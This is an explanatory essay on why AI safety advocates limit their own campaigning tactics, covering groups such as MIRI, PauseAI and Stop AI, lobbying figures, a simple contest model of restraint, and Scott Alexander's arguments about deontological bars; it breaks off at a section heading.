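# Self-imposed tactical restraint and its costs for AI safety advocacy

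## What tactical restraint is and how AI safety advocates came to practise it

Tactical restraint is a movement's refusal to use a tactic that is available to it and that its opponents may use. A party that turns down corporate donations practises it, and so does a protest group that will not block roads. The term refers to how people campaign, not to limits on how fast companies build artificial intelligence. A campaigner who wants AI development stopped immediately can still practise tactical restraint by refusing to blockade a laboratory.

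AI safety advocates try to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Many fear that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves, and some expect that loss of control to kill everyone. Yet they restrict their own tactics in many ways. Nearly all renounce violence and most obey the law. Many also avoid exaggeration, election money, open hostility to AI companies, or alliances with people whose other politics they dislike. The companies and investors who oppose regulation refuse fewer tactics. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, noted a gap between how urgent advocates consider the problem and how open they are to drastic measures. A November 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported a clash among advocates over strategy.

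### Principle, prudence and law

People follow a principled rule when they reject a tactic because they think it is wrong, even if it would work. They practise prudential restraint when they avoid a tactic because they expect it to backfire, and they drop that restraint if their expectation changes. The two can lead to the same conduct for years. But given solid evidence that sabotage would win an international treaty on AI, campaigners who rejected it on principle would still refuse, while those who avoided it out of prudence would have to reconsider.

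It is often hard to tell whether a given limit is principled or prudential. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following among AI safety advocates, ruled out anything violent or illegal in a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, because such acts are the best way to lose all of one's support at once. Taken alone, that is a prudential reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, is harder to classify. Its 2024 communications strategy commits it to blunt honesty in language that sounds like principle: "We are simply telling the truth as we know it." But the three reasons that follow are mostly forecasts. They are that plenty of other groups already make the diplomatic pitch while few make the candid one, that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full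 message will move governments to measures as drastic as the ones MIRI wants. MIRI may well hold honesty as a principle too, but its published defence does not make clear what it would do if candour stopped working.

Some limits come from the law. In the United States, a charity with 501(c)(3) status, which lets donors deduct their gifts from taxable income, may not support or oppose candidates and may lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby freely and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Advocates who run into the charity rules can often set up a sister organisation. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the Center for AI Safety has a 501(c)(4) lobbying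 arm and a political action committee, which is now inactive. (Transformer is a news site on AI politics whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of AI safety work.) These legal limits bind individual organisations rather than the whole movement, and they are partly voluntary, since founders choose a charity's restrictions so that donors can deduct their gifts.

### Why AI safety began with the inside game

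Campaigners call influence through experts, officials and company staff an inside game, and pressure from voters, protesters and the press an outside game. AI safety advocates began almost entirely with the inside game. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts how they took jobs at the leading AI companies, in government and at think tanks. It also quotes a 2025 report by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, which called most AI advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

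The inside game produced policy. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, the British government set up an institute to test advanced models, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 included testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had pushed for. President Trump has since rescinded the Biden order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act.

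Advocates stayed on good terms with the companies largely because they feared starting a race. Alexander's 2022 post answered a question readers often asked him, which was why the movement did not treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. Part of his answer was that people worried about AI had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also argued that a shaming campaign would do most harm to the firms most responsive to shame, and that if those firms slowed down, the lead would pass to others, such as Facebook, that cared less about safety. If the government slowed every American firm, the lead might pass to China. He illustrated the choice with made-up dates, asking whether readers would rather OpenAI reached superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048.

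Safety advocates also had a lot to lose by turning against the companies. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and most potential recruits to safety research were AI researchers who liked their field and would resent an attack on it. Alexander judged the case for opposing the companies "pretty slim". His argument depends heavily on the premise that the leading firms are more careful than the ones behind them, which not everyone accepts. Felix de Simone, an organiser at the protest group PauseAI US, told Transformer that all the leading companies are in "the same race to the bottom".

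Advocates also relied on expert credibility. For years few officials or voters took the idea of an AI catastrophe seriously, so a reputation for sobriety seemed worth protecting. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) says the movement was cautious about campaigning partly because it wanted to be taken seriously. Well-wishers told MIRI's communications manager that MIRI should stay within the range of respectable opinion, save its "status and credibility points", and use none of them on being weird. The best-known product of this approach is a statement on AI risk that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among its backers.

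Another reason was distrust of mass politics. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, Leicht argued that a movement has to draw on grievances people already have, such as environmental worries, dislike of technology companies and fear of inequality, and that fitting its message to them will leave it with very simple claims and little room for clever policy. Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety in 2021, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem, citing the dispute over how much water data centres use. Temperament may matter as well. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has said that people who truly understand AI safety tend not to like protesting. These remarks all date from 2024 or later, when the inside game was long established, so they are better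 evidence of why people stay with it than of why it began.

Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, thinks many specialists underestimate the public's ability to follow a complex subject. She finds it more reasonable for them to worry that public involvement will split the issue along party lines.

### The main groups

The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit that does technical and policy research. MIRI spent roughly its first two decades on technical research into building safe AI and now campaigns for a worldwide halt.

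Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes three newer groups. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, began in 2023. It uses advertising and lobbying and does not organise demonstrations. Its most notable success was getting British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI the same year. It is a network of local groups that calls for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems and holds small, lawful protests. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI practises civil disobedience, and three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, were arrested in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

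Humans First is a populist group that the Center for AI Safety incubated and supported with a loan. It launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan body with a left and a right wing, and in April became a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped to organise the rally before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. (Kremer took no part in the attack itself.)

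Two rival super PAC networks are trying to shape AI policy through elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It set out to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those without one. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), its co-founder Josh Vlasto described the aim more mildly, as a national regulatory framework "with strong and smart guardrails". The other network, Public First, backs candidates who favour regulation. Anthropic, a leading AI company, gave $20 million to its advocacy arm, Public First Action.

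### Who keeps which limit

| Limit | Who keeps it | Who does not | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | PauseAI and Stop AI, in public statements; the vast majority of activists, according to Transformer | No group; a few individuals have allegedly threatened it or have spoken up for it | It loses all support at once (Astral Codex Ten makes this case); Stop AI argues that large nonviolent movements can win quickly |
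| Law-breaking | PauseAI, which forbids members any illegal activity | Stop AI | Leicht warns that protesters who look like crackpots discredit reasonable organisations; Stop AI cites the record of civil disobedience |
| Falsehood and exaggeration | MIRI, which hires writers who keep to valid arguments | No group admits to it; the writer Erik Hoel recommended "panic, lobbying, and outrage" in 2023 | Audiences notice manipulation, and only the plain message justifies drastic measures |
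| Partisan money | Charities, by law; PauseAI US keeps its message bipartisan | Leading the Future and Public First, which spend on elections | Tax law; fear that AI will divide the parties as climate change did |
| Attacks on AI companies | Many safety researchers, especially those inside the companies | PauseAI, Stop AI, Humans First | Attacks hurt the most careful firms and cost researchers access; critics reply that no firm in the race deserves trust |
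| Alliances with populists | Leicht and Nguyen advise against them | The Center for AI Safety, through Humans First | Allies may take over the message; supporters answer that populists can reach voters whom experts cannot |

These limits do not fall on a single scale from moderate to radical. Stop AI breaks the law and has heckled other AI safety advocates at their own events, yet it renounces violence. ControlAI avoids street protest, but it is as harsh as anyone about the AI safety establishment, and its account of its strategy includes more than 500 words of criticism of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The Center for AI Safety went past one limit by helping to create Humans First, but it enforced another in 2025, when it parted with its new director of public engagement, the podcaster John Sherman, after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction"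 to the danger.

People on the left and right disagreed about whom the populist alliance should work with. Alexander McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First, spoke of making "weird bedfellows" in the fight against large AI companies. Spitfire News objected to the group's associations. One of its organisers had praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's national policy framework for AI, and Blackburn had strongly hinted that her online safety bill for children was meant to keep information about transgender people from them. Some conservatives, in contrast, distrusted Humans First because of its links to a research centre whose funders belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that they regard as left-wing. Their criticism seems to have played a large part in the group's decision to become purely conservative, though Kremer says the change was practical because people on each side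 do not trust an organisation that works with the other.

### The turn towards the public

MIRI changed course early. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), senior researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began a new wave of public outreach in early 2023 with a TIME article that was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House briefing. That year MIRI also reordered its aims, putting an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI first, public communication second and research third. Its 2024 strategy still ruled out investing in grassroots advocacy and demonstrations because these did not suit its strengths, though some staff marched as individuals.

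MIRI (2025) told its donors that the effort in 2025 centred on a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two promoted it on CNN and on *War Room*, the right-wing populist Steve Bannon's programme. By the middle of 2026 MIRI had moved closer to ordinary campaigning. In a June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), it introduced a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and other issues as well as extinction. MIRI hopes this will make readers who do not yet worry about extinction more willing to listen. In the same newsletter, it urged supporters to contact their representatives and told them where to register for a protest march in San Francisco.

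Other organisations moved in the same direction. In late 2025 about 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a six-month pause in 2023, began a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation called Protect What's Human (Future of Life Institute, *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*). Early that year a coalition with concerns ranging from safety to labour and art marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* called it the biggest AI protest yet held in Britain. In August Kremer announced a national bus tour against the expansion of data centres (Parks, 2026, *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*).

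Advocates broadened their message as their audience widened. They had long worried that talk of everyday harms would draw attention away from extinction, and perhaps push it out of legislation altogether, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In that article, McCoy argued for starting with job loss and surveillance because people feel these now. Under the programme of Humans in Control, a new grassroots group, volunteers are to question candidates of every party about employment, data centres and child safety as well as about losing control of AI.

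A few people went further than marching. In September 2025 Reichstadter and two others went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. One of them, Michael Trazzi, sat outside Google DeepMind in London for a week. He had found a brief PauseAI protest too easy to ignore, and said that pressure on a company means "coming every day" and "actually being annoying". On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested demonstrators at its San Francisco headquarters (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). On 2 December Elliot Callender, aged 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the same building. A hunger strike departs from the older habit of treating the companies as colleagues, but it is nonviolent and can be lawful, so it is compatible with both limits that PauseAI sets for its members.

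### What would count as a cost

Restraint has a cost only when the movement loses a law, a vote, an ally or a supporter that the refused tactic would have won. Advocates lost a policy when Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, but that loss is a cost of restraint only if something they had declined to do, such as spending heavily on elections, would have saved the order. Nobody can directly observe what a refused tactic would have achieved, so the evidence has to come from comparisons with campaigns that used the tactic, experiments on public opinion, and close contests where a little more pressure could plausibly have changed the result.

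Lost supporters are the easiest downside of restraint to see. If PauseAI's account is right, it lost Kirchner and Reichstadter, two people committed enough to found a rival, because of its rule against illegal acts. We can't tell from that account how many members PauseAI would have lost if it had let them stay and block doors. Dropping a limit can also drive people away. Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's programme who had helped conceive Humans First, left when the group split into right and left because he had wanted it to belong to neither side.

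## The case that restraint gives opponents the advantage

The simplest objection to tactical restraint is that only one side practises it. If AI companies and their investors use every lawful means of influence while safety advocates refuse many of them, the companies will probably win more often, whatever the merits of their position.

Alexander McCoy made a version of this objection in comments to Transformer when he led the left wing of Humans First, a group he has since left. He was answering Leicht's doubts about popular movements, which he called "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" common among AI safety advocates. He argued that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit called GuardRail Now, is mainly worried about extinction but wants to campaign on many other issues too.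 "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination," he told the same site. He wants advocates to seek out parents worried about their children and people living near planned data centres, and says that advocates who won't do so are stuck.

### From organised pressure to a widening gap

*An Activist View of AI Governance* starts from the premise that good policy ideas do not spread or become law on their own. The 2025 series was posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, by the head of a small lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy. A useful technical safety method may catch on without much promotion, because developers want reliable systems anyway, but a law that costs companies money or limits their freedom needs people to push for it.

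The series illustrates the point with a congressional aide who works 3,000 hours a year. The aide covers six policy areas, each with about 20 topics, and each topic has about 25 proposals competing for attention, which leaves one hour a year for each proposal. The series describes the value of policy work as roughly Q × P, the quality of the ideas times the power of the advocacy behind them, so better research adds almost nothing if P is close to zero.

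The series counted about 203 full-time AI governance researchers and 56 full-time advocates in the United States, or more than three researchers for each advocate. The count is one person's reading of public websites and LinkedIn profiles, and some of the researchers also brief officials. Allowing for that, the series still puts the ratio at nearly three to one. It proposes moving as many researchers as possible into advocacy and having the rest work on questions that advocates need answered.

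The case also rests on industry having more money. Meta alone spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Generative Influence* (2026), a review of five years of lobbying records by the watchdog group Public Citizen, found a surge in lobbyists working on AI, the vast majority of them for corporate interests. The LessWrong series counted 299 federal lobbyists at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI in 2024, more than five for every AI safety advocate it counted, though many of the 299 spend their time on copyright, privacy or electricity.

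McCoy concludes that persuasion will never match the industry's "hard power in dollars and political influence" unless advocates ally with groups of voters who have power of their own. Amy Kremer of Humans First holds a similar view. "We will never be able to compete with their money," she told Transformer, adding that the companies cannot buy off the people.

Some companies do spend money to support AI regulation. Anthropic, which funds the pro-regulation network Public First, spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 lobbying on subjects that included AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Industries that AI threatens also spend heavily. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, Bloomberg Government reports. Safety advocates could gain from such allies, but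 only if they were willing to campaign on issues like copyright that have little to do with extinction.

The last step in the argument is that each tactic advocates refuse adds to their opponents' advantage. A movement with little money depends on cheap tactics, such as protests, alliances and vivid language, and these are the ones AI safety advocates have been most reluctant to use. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for online creators who cover AI safety, complains that people in the field seldom act without "absolute concrete proof" that a tactic will work, but nobody can supply such proof for a tactic the movement has never tried.

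Advocates have also hoped that modest demands would soften the opposition. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered only very large or costly models and required published safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protections. Leading AI companies fought it and the governor vetoed it. Some activists have concluded that no safety law worth having will be mild enough for the companies to accept. One veto is weak evidence for that, and a mild demand is not the same as a mild tactic. The LessWrong series argues more persuasively that the companies already employ lobbyists for other fights, so those lobbyists will oppose a serious bill whenever it is introduced, however politely its supporters behave.

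Even some defenders of moral limits allow for this reasoning. Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* exempts cases where keeping a rule means "playing cooperate while your enemy plays defect".

### The argument as a contest

Economists often describe such struggles with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. In the best-known version, which Gordon Tullock published in 1980, a side's chance equals its effort divided by the total effort of both sides. Langtry (2022) applies this version to lobbying in *Inside the West Wing*. He defines effort as anything that makes legislators more likely to vote a side's way, including giving them well-paid second jobs and campaigning among their local voters. By that definition, protests and lobbyists' salaries both count as effort.

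Effort need not count equally for both sides. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, derives a general formula in which each contestant's effort has its own weight. For two sides, the simplest case is

$$p = \frac{a x}{a x + y}$$

where *x* is what the restrained side spends, *y* is what its opponents spend, and *a* is how effective the restrained side's permitted tactics are compared with the full range.

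In an example with invented numbers, both sides spend 100, but the restrained side's tactics are 0.7 times as effective. Its effective effort is 70 out of a total of 170, so it wins 41% of the time instead of 50%. To win half the time, it must spend 100 ÷ 0.7, or about 143.

Restraint may also earn trust, if officials and voters are more willing to believe a movement that keeps to its rules. Trust would then multiply the effectiveness of the movement's permitted tactics. To make up for a factor of 0.7, it would have to make them at least 43% more effective (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). With a smaller gain, restraint still lowers the movement's chance of winning.

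Small sacrifices alone could produce a figure like 0.7. Three refusals that each reduced a movement's effectiveness by a tenth would bring it down to about 0.73, if the losses compounded.

The size of the penalty also depends on how quickly results grow with effort, which is set by the exponent *r* in Yu's full formula for a contestant's strength, *b* + *ax^r*. With diminishing returns (*r* = 0.5), the restrained side needs about 204 units of effort to draw level, instead of 143. With increasing returns (*r* = 2), it needs about 120.

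The term *b* is a head start, meaning strength that a contestant has without any effort. Companies that want no new law probably have one. Langtry points out that when an interest group defends the status quo and nobody proposes a change, the group wins without lobbying at all, because the legislature has nothing to vote on. If we give the opponents a head start worth 100 in the example, the restrained side's chance falls from 41% to 26%. (Without restraint it would be 33%.)

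The example also assumes that opponents keep their spending at 100, though they have no reason to. In Langtry's model, an interest group first responds to greater effort from the other side by spending more, and cuts back only when winning becomes too expensive. A movement that raised its spending to 143 might therefore still be behind. AI companies' lobbying did jump in the third quarter of 2026 as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

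### Staying out of politics versus refusing certain methods

In this model, a movement can weaken itself by staying out of politics, which lowers *x*, or by taking part but refusing methods such as lying, sabotage or violence, which may lower *a*. The table compares the two, again with invented numbers. The ratio of 20 to 100 is close to the ratio the series gives for AI safety advocates to big-company lobbyists.

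| Illustrative case | Advocates spend | Effectiveness | Opponents spend | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely takes part, keeps its rules | 20 | 0.7 | 100 | 12% |
| Barely takes part, drops its rules | 20 | 1.0 | 100 | 17% |
| Matches its opponents, keeps its rules | 100 | 0.7 | 100 | 41% |
| Matches its opponents, drops its rules | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 50% |

A movement that barely takes part gains about four percentage points by dropping its rules, and 29 by keeping them and taking part on equal terms. The comparison is a little unfair, since going from 20 to 100 takes money and people, while dropping a rule requires neither up front. But it suggests that a movement as small as this one should worry about its size first.

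Most people who argue against restraint are attacking abstention. McCoy wants organised voters and broader alliances. Sherman wants advocates to cover more subjects and appeal more directly to ordinary people's sense of unfairness, so that unsafe AI becomes "bad for business". He has said that he regrets his remark about burning down labs, and that he meant the public would reasonably want to shut the race down. Activists who talk of going to war with the companies tend to add that they mean it metaphorically.

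The LessWrong series does recommend some restraint. It advises advocates to stay calm and polite, to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, and to leave public advocacy to others if they cannot keep their partisan feelings out of it. But it criticises organisations that work on catastrophic AI risk while presenting themselves as ordinary think tanks to avoid controversy, and calls for them to be more political and more candid. It argues that politicians who take them for ordinary think tanks will have no special reason to call them in an AI emergency, and that those who see through the presentation will not trust them.

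These arguments therefore give little support for dropping honesty or nonviolence. The figures on lobbyists and researchers show that the movement is small, but not that it would do better by exaggerating or blocking doors. The model cannot show this either, because setting *a* at 0.7 assumes that the refused tactics work. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by tactic. If a harsh tactic drives away more support than it attracts, refusing it makes a movement more effective. With *a* at 1.2, for example, the restrained side would win 55% of the time at equal spending.

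Some limits affect both numbers. An alliance with populists raises *x* by bringing in people, but it may also lower *a* by damaging the movement's credibility. Opponents of Humans First, for example, call it a fake grassroots group, and one political consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that photographs of its protesters were AI-generated. Transformer found this kind of criticism mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington, so the damage may be small, although President Trump listens to some of the critics.

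Transformer adds the argument that abstention leaves angry people without a political outlet. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a petrol bomb thrown at Sam Altman's house. The site argued that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about AI before building a movement that could turn their fear into political action. It noted that decades of climate activism have not produced a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. However, the suspect doesn't fit this argument well, because he had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public online forum and so had already found a group that offered lawful ways to act.

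### Would mass politics push extinction off the agenda?

Many people who agree that the movement is too small still oppose turning it into a mass movement, because a larger movement may stop asking for what its founders wanted. Leicht warns of an "omnicause", a movement that takes up everyone's complaints and loses its original aims.

There are signs of this already. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who thinks AI could wipe out humanity, went to a London protest in February 2026 that PauseAI organised with a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that he found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and did not want to support the mood of general left-wing hostility to big technology companies. Another marcher complained that even PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction.

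Some also fear that someone more skilled will take over the movement. They cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to restrain the American railways but which the railways arguably came to use against their competitors. AI companies might likewise back a licensing panel, win seats on it, and have it forbid everyone else's research.

McCoy replies that keeping quiet will not protect the issue. If the AI safety movement doesn't take ordinary politics seriously, he says, "its concerns will be left out" of whatever Congress passes. A 2025 survey by the research group Seismic gives him some support. It found that extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. A campaign about extinction alone therefore starts with few natural allies and may have no place on the agenda to lose. McCoy also thinks the different worries have a common cause.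 He calls job losses, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody, and he thinks the same lack of accountability makes extinction possible.

The turnout at protests only partly supports his view. Understanding AI reports that American AI safety protests used to attract about 25 people. The Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026 attracted about 200. That is a large increase for a protest whose main demand was that companies commit to pausing if their rivals do, but the turnout was still tiny by the standards of mass politics.

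A coalition would not necessarily put extinction on the agenda, though McCoy is probably right that abstaining does not keep it there. A broad alliance could put all its effort into passing a child safety law and succeed, and the law might do nothing about the training of dangerous models.

Advocates can use the earlier illustration to estimate roughly how much dilution to accept. Suppose joining a coalition raises the chance of passing a law from 12% to 41%. Joining is then worthwhile if the coalition's law would reduce the risk of catastrophe at least 30% as much as the law the advocates would have written alone. If it would reduce the risk by less than that, they would do better to campaign alone, even though they would usually lose.

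Safety advocates' control over their message depends partly on who runs the organisation. A director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other harms from AI. The branch accepts them and, in its meetings with politicians, tries to bring the conversation back to extinction. It can do this because its own volunteers hold the meetings. Advocates would have less control in an alliance with trade unions or data-centre protesters, who have their own demands and speak to politicians for themselves.

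## The case for keeping the rules even when opponents do not

Most critics of restraint in AI safety want more campaigning, and few defend lying. *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014), by Scott Alexander, answers someone who had defended it, whom Alexander calls Andrew Cord. Cord said that in a war for survival you use every weapon you have, because the enemy will, and that people who complain of losing should copy the winners' tactics. They were arguing about feminism and false statistics, not AI, but anyone who keeps rules against a less scrupulous opponent has to answer the same argument.

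Alexander pointed out that the most fitting reply he could make would be to spread malicious lies about Cord. Cord thought sexism was harmful enough to justify lying, and Alexander thought the same of dishonest debate, so Cord could hardly object by his own standard.

Defenders of the rules make four main arguments. People misjudge when breaking a rule will help. Rules survive only if even people who feel certain they are right keep them. Honest argument, unlike rhetoric and force, favours whoever is right. And a reputation for restraint earns trust that is hard to regain once lost. These arguments apply to different tactics, and some are much stronger than others.

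### Misjudging when to break a rule

In *What Deontological Bars?*, Alexander discusses people who try to do whatever improves the world unless it breaks a hard-and-fast rule, which he calls a deontological bar. His example is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Bad policy can kill thousands of people, but someone who assassinates a very bad leader to prevent those deaths may bring about chaos or tyranny instead of getting a better ruler. Even a brilliant forecaster can't easily know that they are one, because far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than actually are.

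Suppose, hypothetically, that breaking a rule does 10 units of good when the forecast behind it is right and 5 units of harm when it is wrong. Breaking the rule then does more good than harm on average only if the forecast has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If just one in five of the people who feel sure are right, each breach does an average of 2 units of net harm (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2), even though everyone who broke the rule expected to do good.

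Alexander's 2014 essay gives an example from his own life. When he was young he thought being transgender was stupid, but as a liberal he left transgender people alone and got upset with anyone who tried to have them fired. He later decided he had been badly wrong, but because he had kept to his rules, the mistake had done little damage.

AI safety advocates should expect to make mistakes. Leicht notes that some might have built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around rules for models trained with more than about 10^25 calculations. By 2025 either demand would have been basically unworkable. A campaign that had lied or broken the law to win one of them would still have had a bad reputation after most of the benefit was gone.

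High stakes complicate the argument. If a correct breach did 1,000 units of good instead of 10, the same one-in-five odds would favour breaking the rule, and people who expect AI to kill everyone think the stakes are that high. But the possible harm grows too. If a scandal destroys the chance of an international treaty, the movement has lost what it broke the rule to get, and the odds matter as much as before.

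The argument is also weaker for mild tactics, because a group that tries a frightening advertisement can withdraw it and learn from the result. Doubts about one's own judgement are a good reason to refuse acts that are hard to undo, but not to refuse every experiment.

### Rules have to bind people who feel certain

A rule that people can break whenever they feel sure enough protects nobody, because fanatics feel sure. Alexander imagines a radical Catholic who kills Protestants until radical Protestants start killing Catholics. Eventually both sides agree to stop the killing, but each then tries to outlaw the other's worship whenever it holds power, until they agree to stop that too. He compares the first agreement to the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland and the second to the First Amendment. In both, each side gave up a tactic it thought it was entitled to use.

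Governments enforce bargains like those, but nobody enforces a general rule against malicious lies. Cord argued that his own choice of weapons had no effect on which weapons others used against him. Alexander described two ways such rules can survive without an enforcer. People who cooperate can seek each other out and form communities that outsiders want to join. Societies also inherit norms, which last as long as people punish the occasional offender. He cited a Republican who claimed that an opponent had backed President Obama's economic policies 97% of the time, when the figure covered all votes, not just those on economic policy. The claim was misleading but started from a real number, which Alexander took as a sign that people who mislead still fear exposure.

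Cord's objection is persuasive when applied to AI safety's main opponents. Accurate leaflets from PauseAI are unlikely to make Leading the Future soften its advertisements. But advocates have more influence over each other. If one group exaggerates, others will claim the right to do the same, and officials who can't tell the groups apart will discount them all. Alexander worried more about false statistics from people his own community trusted than about the lies of creationists, whom it had stopped listening to long ago. He wrote that once one person gets an exception, a second demands one too and a third walks out.

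He conceded that this kind of niceness works only once some level of civilisation exists, and that Jews who resisted the Nazis nonviolently did not have a good record. He also accepts a good deal of coercion. *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness* (2016) lists cases he considers justified, such as refusing to return a repeat drunk driver's licence and arresting a rancher who will not pay taxes. But the harshness has to come from people acting together. By that standard, advocates can campaign for a law that shuts down an AI company's training runs, which is severe coercion, and still condemn a lone saboteur who tries to shut them down.

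### Alexander's test for a deontological bar

By 2026 Alexander was less sure which actions were off limits. He wrote *What Deontological Bars?* because two camps in AI safety each suspected the other of violating a deontological bar. Some who want a pause suspect that such a bar forbids supporting AI companies, because the companies are racing to build something that could end the world. Alexander compares this to a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become a concentration camp guard if they could get away with being 10% less brutal than average. Some who work with the companies worry about mass activism, with its vapid slogans and alliances with figures such as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, because organisers have little control over who turns up.

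He starts from the familiar test of acting as if everyone will follow the same rule. The test forbids assassination, but it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army, since a world without armies would have no wars. Yet disarming alone would be disastrous.

Alexander's first repair is to forbid people only from being the first to break a norm that generally works. Ukraine can then keep its army, because other countries have theirs. But zealots will always find some sign that a norm has collapsed. Alexander thinks that even a successful assassination of President Trump would not entitle Republicans to retaliate in kind, but he expects that someone would disagree. The repair also permits too much. Bloggers clearly do not generally refrain from mild misinformation, so it would allow him to mislead his readers, which he believes he should not do even to raise money for an excellent charity.

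The final version of his rule forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, except where a norm is so broken that keeping it means cooperating while an enemy defects. The exception covers Ukraine but not him, because other bloggers' falsehoods are not aimed at him and do not make his defeat certain.

Alexander can't say how large a loss would trigger the exception. He decides that losing 10% of his subscriptions to less honest rivals would not be enough, nor would his political causes losing 10% of their votes that way. He has no figure that would be enough, and he doubts that passing any figure could make a forbidden act permissible.

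The answer may depend on the consequences of losing support. A blogger who loses 10% of subscribers still has a blog, but a candidate who would have won by 52 votes to 48 loses the election if a tenth of those supporters become apathetic, leaving about 47 votes. Because a modest loss of support can mean total defeat in politics, a campaigner in a close race could claim the exception almost every time. In the earlier contest example, restraint cut the chance of winning from 50% to 41%, which is a real loss but far from certain defeat.

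Alexander judges mass activism leniently, finding it hard to think of a norm more thoroughly broken than one against using mass politics. It would still seem bad to him if the pause movement became as unscrupulous as the worst existing movements, though he thinks it is nowhere near that. He suggests the limit could be behaving no worse than average or no worse than one's actual opponents, among whom he names Leading the Future. He concludes that neither camp is currently exceeding its limit.

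Both limits could loosen over time. If every movement that behaves better than average relaxes to the average, the average falls. A campaigner who overestimates how badly opponents behave will go further than they did and give them an excuse to do the same. Alexander offers these limits as guesses, and they are much looser than the position in his 2014 essay, which refused all exceptions.

A reader replied on LessWrong that whether someone has broken a deontological rule must depend on what that person believes. Intent matters in deontological ethics, so a guest breaks a house rule by smashing a glass on purpose but not by dropping one. On this view, an employee breaks a rule against building dangerous AI only if she believes her company may well cause great harm, and an organiser breaks a rule against stoking violence only if he expects his campaign to lead to it. By the same reasoning,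 critics who think these people have the facts wrong should tell them so rather than accuse them of breaking a rule.

This would settle many of the accusations between the two camps, but it would do little about self-deception. An organiser who avoids thinking about who might turn up never forms the belief that would make them guilty. The law covers such people with the concept of recklessness, and a workable rule would probably need something similar.

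### Honest argument as an asymmetric weapon

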